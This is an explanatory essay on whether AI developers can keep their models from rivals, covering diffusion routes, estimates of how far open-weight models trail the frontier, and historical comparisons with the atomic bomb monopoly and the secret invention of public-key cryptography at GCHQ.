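# Whether an AI project can keep control of its technology

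## What it means to keep control of an AI technology

A project keeps control of a technology as long as it decides who else may have it, when, and on what terms. Governments have sought such control over weapons and codes. Several AI developers now seek it over their most capable models by withholding a model altogether, releasing it only to chosen users, or selling its answers while keeping the model on their own computers.

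Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI rest on the assumption that people outside the leading project will soon have whatever it builds. If that is true, a careful project that declines to build or release something dangerous only delays its arrival, and what matters is how people use the extra time. If it is false, it matters a great deal which project leads. A project whose rivals never catch up might come to dominate them, which writers on AI strategy call having a decisive strategic advantage, and its care or carelessness could then determine the outcome for everyone else. Whether an AI system obeys its own developer is a separate question, since a company could keep a model from every rival and still fail to make it behave.

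### What there is to control

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a learning algorithm processes large amounts of text, code and images and adjusts the weights until the model answers well. After that, anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model, for far less than it cost to make. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, and concluded that many more actors could afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

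Developers produce weights using compute, training data and algorithms. Compute, the computing power a developer uses to train or run models, comes from specialised chips in large buildings. Training data is partly public and partly the developer's own. Algorithms come with know-how, much of it unwritten, about which methods work at scale and which fail after months of expense. A method is much easier to lose than a data centre, because someone can reveal it in a conversation.

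A developer can also control access. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its service, so it can refuse customers, watch for misuse and shut the service down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

### Five routes out

Unaffiliated actors are states, companies, groups or people outside the project who are not bound by its rules. They can obtain the technology through publication or open release, theft, reproduction, distillation or the departure of staff.

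Open release is the most obvious way to lose control of an AI technology. In February 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia posted StyleGAN, a generator of photorealistic faces, for anyone to use, and by the end of that year fake social media accounts were using faces it had made. Theft covers any copying without permission, whether by an intruder or by someone the developer trusted. Within a week after Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model can also be stolen before its release.

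Reproduction means independently building an equivalent technology, without a copy of the original. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and by that December DeepMind had developed Gopher, which did better on a wide range of tests. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until December 2021, so an outsider relying on announcements would have estimated the lag at nineteen months, when it was about seven.

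Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trying to recreate ChatGPT spent less than $600 to train their own model, Alpaca, on answers from an OpenAI model. They started from the weights of Meta's LLaMA, so the $600 excludes the cost of training that model. Distillation can therefore be combined with the use of another developer's weights.

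An engineer who changes employers remembers which training methods worked, even without taking any files. That knowledge is most valuable to a company that lacks the resources for many failed experiments. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asks whether talent and distillation can make up for a shortage of compute. The shortage is severe. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

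A developer can close some of these routes by itself. If it never releases the weights, nobody can download them from its website, and if it offers no service, rivals have almost no outputs to train on. It can only partly prevent theft and staff departures, because it cannot fully ensure security or loyalty. Whether others reproduce its technology is mostly beyond its control. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years, even when the original model was available only through a service, because many of the best models used simple techniques and freely available data.

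### Who will have it, and how soon

"Others will have it before long" is really several claims, and people who agree with one of them often argue as if they had established another. In rising order of strength:

1. At least one rival state or company will acquire the technology.
2. Several will.
3. Any competent group will.

Each of these can end in "eventually" or "within months", which makes six claims. The strongest is that any competent group will have the technology within months. It implies the other five, but none of them implies it.

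Gopher is good evidence that one rival can match a leader within months. But DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company and had staff and computers that very few organisations could equal, so the case doesn't show what a university or a small state could have done. A diverse group of researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and released the result, OpenFold, for anyone to use, but only about two years after DeepMind's announcement. These two cases don't show that followers are both fast and numerous, because the fast follower had great resources and the one with fewer resources was slow. Anderljung and colleagues, who list both cases, warn that their examples are not necessarily typical. Nuclear weapons are a familiar example of a technology that a second state soon acquired but most states never have.

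With AI, the weakest claim, that one rival will catch up, can lead directly to the strongest, that everyone will have the technology. If a single rival catches up and releases its model's weights, every group with the hardware to run the model has the capability, including groups that could never have trained it. How widely the capability spreads then depends on its least restrictive holder, and hardly at all on how many others could build it. The hardware is a modest barrier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance (the highest level any developer has reached at a given time) within a year or less. Falling costs also let more groups train models themselves. Still, companies release weights for their own commercial or political reasons, and they could stop. The argument that everyone will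 have a technology because Chinese companies now give theirs away therefore depends on those companies continuing to do so.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

Followers can reach every level the leader has ever reached and still never catch up, because the leader keeps improving. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, that scores 151.6. Anyone could then download a model roughly as capable as the one only OpenAI had eight months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The match between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 is approximate, since each score has an error range of about eleven points, but the pattern is general. Over the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by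 four months on average, or eight points.

Those two averages look inconsistent. By a separate count from Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, at which rate eight points is nearer seven months of progress than four. Part of the explanation is probably in how people measure lag. The definition that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses is typical. For an open model released on date D with score S,

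lag = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with a GPT-5.4 that was 3.4 months old, and its lag was therefore 3.4 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 60 on the same index, and those nine points do not enter the formula. Because the frontier moves in jumps, a follower can draw level with a fairly recent model and still be a long way behind the newest.

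The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten on those with private questions, as one would expect if developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to tests they can see. In hacking and cyber defence, open models trail by more than their general average: six to seven months in Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026, and four to seven in an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). It is easy to confuse general ability with ability in one field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that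 rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. It may be, but key benchmarks do not measure cyber capability, and the October estimate falls within Amodei's range. All these figures compare only models that outsiders can test, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best model to itself.

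SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes the gap between laboratories as a cycle. One laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, others work out what it did and copy it, the gap closes, and a new advance opens it again. The firm concludes that "nothing stays secret forever", meaning that others eventually reach any given level of ability. Whether that is worrying depends on the danger. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, that level of ability is harmful even if a better model exists elsewhere. If the fear is that one project will dominate the rest, only the distance to the frontier matters. For defence, both the level of ability and the lead matter, since a leader with a stronger model may be able to find and repair weaknesses before followers can exploit them.

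### Suleyman's argument from history

The best-known argument from history that control fails comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down technologies. They hold that almost every foundational technology since stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely, in waves that each form around a technology with many uses. Rivalry between states, huge profits and a research culture that publishes add unusually strong incentives in the case of AI. "Containment is not, on the face of it, possible", they write, but they insist that it must be. In Roland Berger's interview *AI and society*, Suleyman also said that no element of containment has obvious precedents.

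Suleyman (2024) reports in *Containment for AI* that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's, and around 1,000 fifty years later. He adds that Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile in 1885, but that a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. In this article he drops the book's "almost" and applies the law to every foundational technology, with nuclear weapons as at best "a very partial and uneasy exception".

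Examples of technologies spreading over fifty or a hundred years are evidence that everyone gets a technology eventually, but not that everyone gets it "within months". Benz was also trying to sell cars, so their spread is weak evidence about a technology whose maker guards it. Some of the other examples are about losing control of how people use a technology, which is different from losing control of who can have it. In *From the Page*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2025) recalls that Edison invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts and was horrified when most buyers wanted it for music.

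The sample is also skewed, because technologies that spread are easy to see, while those that their makers abandoned or kept secret are little known or forgotten. The book's glossary makes this worse by defining a wave as the global diffusion of a generation of technology, which excludes anything that never diffused. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas raised this objection in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), arguing that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising range of promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was never built. States dropped most of the thirty or more nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a stricter kind of case, in which an actor could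 expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harm to others.

Some cases on lists of abandoned technologies may not be examples of restraint. Electric cars held a large share of the American market around 1900 and then lost it, but the reason may have been poor batteries. Maas also grants that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long and costly development with nothing to sell along the way. Moreover, abandoned projects are evidence about whether people can decide not to build a technology. To learn whether a project can keep control of one it has already built, we would want to count the secrets that were successfully kept, which are the cases least likely to become known.

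Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reply in *The future of AI is already written* that restraint succeeds only where people give up little by it. They run Mechanize, an automation company, and so have a stake in the answer. They argue that opponents could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at nearly the same price, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. In their view, attempts to prevent a technology fail when it promises quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, for example, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. They accept that even such a technology might be delayed. In a rebuttal published by the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism", says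 it is closer to faith than to law, and argues that people have steered technology before.

The conditional rule is more believable than Suleyman's universal one, and AI plainly promises large gains, but the rule is hard to apply in advance. One can always decide afterwards whether a weapon's advantage was overwhelming, based on whether the ban collapsed or the weapon was given up. The essay's main evidence for inevitability is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Each example involves two inventors, so the examples support the claim that one rival will soon arrive but leave open how many more will follow.

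## The atomic bomb: a four-year monopoly and a slow spread

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Eight decades after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no group outside a government does. The Soviet bomb is the standard example of a rival catching up sooner than the leader expected. The slow spread since then is the best evidence that the rest of the world won't necessarily get a technology once one rival has it.

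### Physicists try to keep a secret

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those split more nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists found the proposal alien to science and suspected that he was after money.

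When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard was living there without a job. A chain reaction would be possible only if each fission released more than one neutron, and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris were trying to find out whether it did. Fermi answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that bombs might follow and that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. He had sent no cable by mid-March, when the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

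The number of neutrons was still unpublished, so Szilard and his friends tried again. On 31 March they cabled Paris to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, and two prominent British physicists promised their support, but Joliot-Curie refused. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

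The French had several reasons for refusing Szilard's pact. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They needed to be first to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also couldn't believe that every laboratory would honour a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Szilard needed the consent of only one other team doing the same experiment, and he failed to get it.

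He did better a year later, when France was falling to the German army. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives a reason to doubt this: Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. By that summer the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to submit papers on fission to a committee of physicists. Within weeks the committee was censoring the whole field without any government order.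 But Soviet scientists noticed that prominent names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### Secret plants and stolen designs

The American government did not fully commit to building an atomic bomb until September 1942. Over the next three years the bomb programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, spent more than a hundred times what the government had spent on the subject in the previous three years. The total came to $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of one year's national income. At its peak the project employed some 125,000 people.

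Most of the money went on making the explosive material. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. Separation took about 60% of the budget. The alternative was plutonium, which a reactor makes out of ordinary uranium and which chemists can extract. But a plutonium bomb fizzles unless its parts come together extremely fast, so the designers surrounded a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that crush it inwards. This method, called implosion, was the hardest design problem. A spy could carry away the scientific work on paper, but by Ord's account all of that work, theoretical and practical, came to only 8% of the project's cost.

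Soviet spies took perhaps 10,000 pages of secret information about the bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the secret British report on whether a bomb was feasible, at about the time American scientists first learned of its contents. In March 1943 the Soviet programme learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who came with the British team to Los Alamos, the American design laboratory, in August 1944. He handed over detailed documents on the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, described it independently, which helped convince Soviet officials that the design was not a trick. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a copy of the American one.

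The Soviets also learned from what the Americans published. In August 1945 the US government issued an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, partly to establish what its scientists could and could not discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem the authorities had meant to leave out, and the second version removed it. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

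Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. Ord gives one to two years as the common estimate. The higher figure comes from Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in 1943 instead of after the war. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which makes the saving two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, points out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously that it may have reduced their uncertainty without saving any time. These are judgements that can't be tested. Even on Holloway's figures, perfect security would have extended the monopoly only from four years to six or seven.

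### The secret that Hiroshima gave away

Before August 1945, any government interested in a bomb had to consider spending a fortune on something that might not work. In 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 tons with a reflector around it. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain estimated that it would need a pound or two. The British report of 1941 estimated that a separation plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that.

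Suppose a government values having the bomb at V, and believes that spending C will produce one with probability p. If the attempt fails, the money is gone. The project is worth starting only if

pV > C.

Stolen designs reduce C and raise p, but only for the state that has the spies. The destruction of Hiroshima raised p to nearly one for every capable state at once. Ord compares the position before Hiroshima to an auction in which every bidder pays and a bid that is too low wins nothing. The Soviet government expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that Britain, America and Germany were all working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. German experiments in April 1942 indicated that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach, but the physicists never used this result to press for a much larger effort, and the work lost priority.

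In principle, the United States could keep the design of its bomb secret indefinitely, but it could not use the bomb without revealing that one could be built. That was the most useful secret for other countries to learn, in that it reached all of them without any effort on their part and removed the main reason not to try. It helped only those that already wanted a bomb and could pay for one. If the cost of a bomb (C) was greater than its value to a country (V), being certain of success did not make it worth building.

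### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials tried to predict the end of the monopoly before it had started. In June 1945, a meeting with industrialists convinced the government's advisory committee on the bomb that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Later guesses varied more widely. Most of those below come from Gordin's essay *How Long Until Armageddon?*, which examines why so many of them were wrong.

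| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Six years | 1951 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Groves | June 1948 | Not within ten years of the war's end, even with American blueprints | After 1955 |
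| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |
| *Actual test* | | | *August 1949* |

The physicists predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb more accurately than Groves did, although he knew far more about the project. Groves had good reasons for his estimate. War on the Rocks recounts that an industrialist had told the government the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the American one for separating uranium, and five just to develop the porous barrier inside it. Groves also knew that the United States and its partners had secretly bought up nearly all the uranium anyone had found. Gordin judges that Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down. But he left out Stalin, who could impose the project on a ruined economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central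 Asia. Groves also seems not to have allowed for the spies.

Gordin adds that few forecasters said whether having the bomb meant having the knowledge, a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. People who said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away were still saying so in 1948. The CIA's forecast, made eleven months before the Soviet test, was the most official of these and one of the worst.

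The uranium purchases were the most ambitious attempt to control the bomb's raw materials. Ord estimates that the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and Gordin puts their share of all known uranium at 97%, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The purchases did hurt the Soviet programme, which was short of uranium. According to its head, uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany brought forward the first Soviet reactor by about a year. But a monopoly of known deposits could last only until others went prospecting. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when it was useful mainly as a yellow pigment. Once governments did, it turned out to be fairly plentiful, and a state that was willing to pay could extract it from poor ore.

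The monopoly also did not enable the United States to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The Soviets kept quiet about their test, partly because they feared an attack before they had a stockpile, but no attack came. The American lead was even shorter for the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful. The United States tested one in 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

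### Why most states never followed

In March 1963 there were four nuclear powers. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president of the 1970s facing as many as 25. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and his numbers were partly a warning about what might happen if negotiations failed. Governments acted on such warnings, so the low count does not prove he misjudged the danger.

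Inability explains only part of the gap. In 1946, Bethe and Seitz considered whether Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland could build a bomb in about five years. Only the first three now have one. Maas's count of abandoned programmes supports the same conclusion.

A bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined directly. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. A state that wants the material must build enrichment plants or reactors, which are expensive and hard to hide, and it needs more material for every additional bomb. The difficulty of getting the material is also the most convincing reason why no terrorist group has built a bomb. A group without territory has nowhere to put such a plant, so it would have to steal or buy the material.

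The bottleneck has loosened over time. During the war, engineers in three countries failed to make centrifuges work, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. Small Soviet and American teams succeeded afterwards with changes that Ord calls relatively minor, and centrifuges proved about fifty times more efficient than other methods. This led to the worst leak in the history of nuclear weapons technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges for civilian fuel. He took designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, which tested bombs in 1998. His network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave Libya a bomb design. It operated for well over a decade before American and British intelligence broke it up in 2003 and 2004. Of its three customers, only North Korea has the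 bomb, and it had already produced plutonium on its own. Libya had the plans and many of the parts, but gave up its programme without having enriched uranium for a weapon.

**Skill.** Libya's failure is also evidence that designs are not enough. Much of what engineers know about casting plutonium or balancing a centrifuge is tacit, meaning that they learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, although every later programme knew that a bomb was possible and most had better information. But lack of skill is hard to separate from lack of material or urgency. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos and still took until 1952 to build a bomb, and it mainly lacked plants to make the nuclear material.

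**Treaty and inspections.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had tested a bomb by then promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The treaty's effect on the spread of the bomb is hard to measure, because governments that don't want one are the most willing to sign. But it does make cheating riskier, and it reassures states that their neighbours are not seeking a bomb either. Its members are now divided, and SIPRI reports that their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

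**Guarantees.** An ally that trusts the United States to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary, has less need of its own. Washington has also used that protection as leverage, as in the 1970s, when it pressed South Korea to abandon a secret weapons programme by putting the alliance in question. When allies trust the guarantee less, they look for protection elsewhere. In 2025 Germany and several other European states showed interest in sharing French and British nuclear protection, but not in having their own bombs.

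Israel and the United States have used force against other countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's uranium-enrichment plants. Iran has declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, but has not let anyone inspect it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026. By mid-November inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. The attacks clearly set Iran's programme back, but they left outsiders knowing much less about it.

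These causes support one another. Inspections work because enrichment needs large plants, and an air force can bomb those plants only because they stay in one place. Treaties and guarantees mean little to a terrorist group, so control of the material is almost the only reason no non-state group has a bomb.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Politicians and AI executives often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and some have called for an AI version of the IAEA, but the comparison has many critics. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept one important similarity, which is that both technologies depend on physical inputs that few actors control. For AI these are advanced chips, and the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power. AI Frontiers'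 *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects this similarity too. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. It argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium because smugglers can move chips and rivals can learn to make them.

That objection makes the nuclear case look simpler than it was. Uranium ore was never scarce for long, and Khan's network smuggled centrifuges. The capacity to enrich uranium on a large scale did stay scarce, and chip factories and large data centres are like enrichment plants in that they are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. The bigger difference is that the weights of an AI model are the finished product and copying them costs almost nothing, whereas a country that stole a perfect bomb design in 1945 would still have needed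 years of industrial work, and would have had to repeat part of that work for each bomb.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military use, since a power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, whereas a model that helps to design medicines may also help to design poisons. They are right about AI, but they overstate how clear the line is for nuclear technology. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and this is how a civilian programme in the Netherlands came to supply Pakistan's weapons programme. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, while nobody has a comparable way to measure a chatbot user's intentions.

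AI Frontiers raises another difference, which affects how much a lead is worth. Even one crude, old bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how good it is compared with others. China gained a great deal in 1964 by reaching the American level of 1945. An AI company that reaches its rival's level of two years ago may gain very little in competition with that rival.

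Ord thinks the comparison is most useful on espionage. Key ideas from the American and British programmes reached Moscow between about two months and two years after the breakthrough. He infers that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would keep its ideas secret for no longer than that, and that its rivals would then be so close behind that it could not leave safety research until the end. He concedes that the Soviets had unusual help from sympathisers in the West. His inference also leaves out the time it takes to put stolen ideas to use. The Soviets knew about plutonium by 1943 and had detailed implosion drawings by 1945, but they had no bomb until 1949 because they still had to build the reactors and plants. If progress in AI depends mainly on computing power, a rival that stole ideas would face a similar wait, though one that stole a model's weights would not.

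## Public-key cryptography: a secret rediscovered and an export control abandoned

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Banks, shops and websites now rely on it. Three men at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked it out in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics rediscovered it within a few years. The US government then tried to keep strong versions from spreading abroad until 2000. There was no physical bottleneck to control, like the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb, because anyone with the mathematics and a computer can encrypt a message.

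### Two keys instead of one

In older systems, the sender and recipient share one key that both scrambles and unscrambles the message, and someone has to deliver that key to them safely. Governments sent keys by courier, in satchels handcuffed to the courier's wrist. Delivering keys is much harder in a network. Diffie and Hellman (1976) point out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs. If each pair needs its own key, a thousand users need 499,500 keys.

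In a public-key system the recipient has two keys, a public one that locks and a private one that unlocks. It is as if she handed out open padlocks: anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only she can open it. This requires a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977), in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, used the multiplication of prime numbers, in a method now called RSA after their initials. The recipient picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number e. The sender turns the message into a number M and computes

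C = Mᵉ mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing Mᵉ by n. The recipient gets M back by computing Cᵈ mod n. Her private number d is one for which ed leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, for example, n is 33 and d is 7. The message 4 becomes 31, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 again. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out d, but nobody has a practical way to do the same when each prime has three hundred digits.

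### Four years' work at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces had trouble managing the huge quantities of keys they needed. James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication was impossible without a shared secret. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a 1944 Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two callers had agreed on nothing in advance. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that it could in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970, but it relied on look-up tables far too large to build, so he still needed a practical method.

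James Ellis had proposed public-key encryption at GCHQ, but his number theory was weak, and some colleagues thought the idea was crazy. Clifford Cocks, who had just given up a doctorate in number theory, joined GCHQ in 1973 and heard from his mentor about the problem of making it work. He found a solution overnight, within six weeks of starting the job. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already failed. His method is RSA with the public exponent e equal to the modulus n.

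Two months after Cocks wrote up his method, his colleague Malcolm Williamson described a scheme that used powers of numbers. He later found a simpler one, in which two people openly agree on a number x and a large modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ mod q, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ mod q. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with xᵃᵇ mod q, which they can use as an ordinary key. An eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers has no practical way to compute the key from them.

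GCHQ told its allies about these methods but didn't use them. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but the special hardware the methods needed would have been slow and too expensive. Cocks thinks GCHQ's decision was right at the time.

### Rediscovery without a leak

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley with no background in cryptography, had the same idea in the autumn of 1974 while looking for a course project. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 1974) describes a scheme in which one person sends another N puzzles, each taking N units of work to solve. The other person solves one at random, and its solution becomes their key. Each person does about N units of work, but an eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle to solve and may have to do N². Merkle worked out the basics in a few days. His professor didn't understand the proposal and told him to work on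 data compression, so he dropped the course. A journal rejected the paper in October 1975, after a referee wrote that it was "not in the mainstream of present cryptography thinking", and didn't print it until 1978.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman reached the general idea independently at Stanford. Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues had told him he was crazy to compete with the budget of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. He and Diffie presented the idea in June 1976 without a working method. Ellis read their paper and wrote in July that they had little idea how to find one. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, they had a method a month later. It was the same as Williamson's simpler scheme, except that Diffie and Hellman required q to be prime. In October, an NSA official, Andrew Arenth,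 noted in a memorandum that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography, was no longer a secret.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
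| Key exchange based on powers | Williamson, January 1974 (first scheme), August 1976 (simpler scheme) | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months, or 3 months |

The three-month figure understates Williamson's lead, because he thought of the simpler scheme well before he wrote it up.

In *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), Robert Hannigan, then director of GCHQ, accepted that the outsiders had worked independently and admitted that the agency had not been keen to share. Diffie accepts GCHQ's claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The order of the discoveries is better evidence that the outsiders worked independently than either man's word, because anyone who had seen the British papers would have had Cocks's method from the start, and Diffie and Hellman began without a method. Ellis's account of the British work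 also doesn't include Merkle's puzzles or Diffie and Hellman's digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

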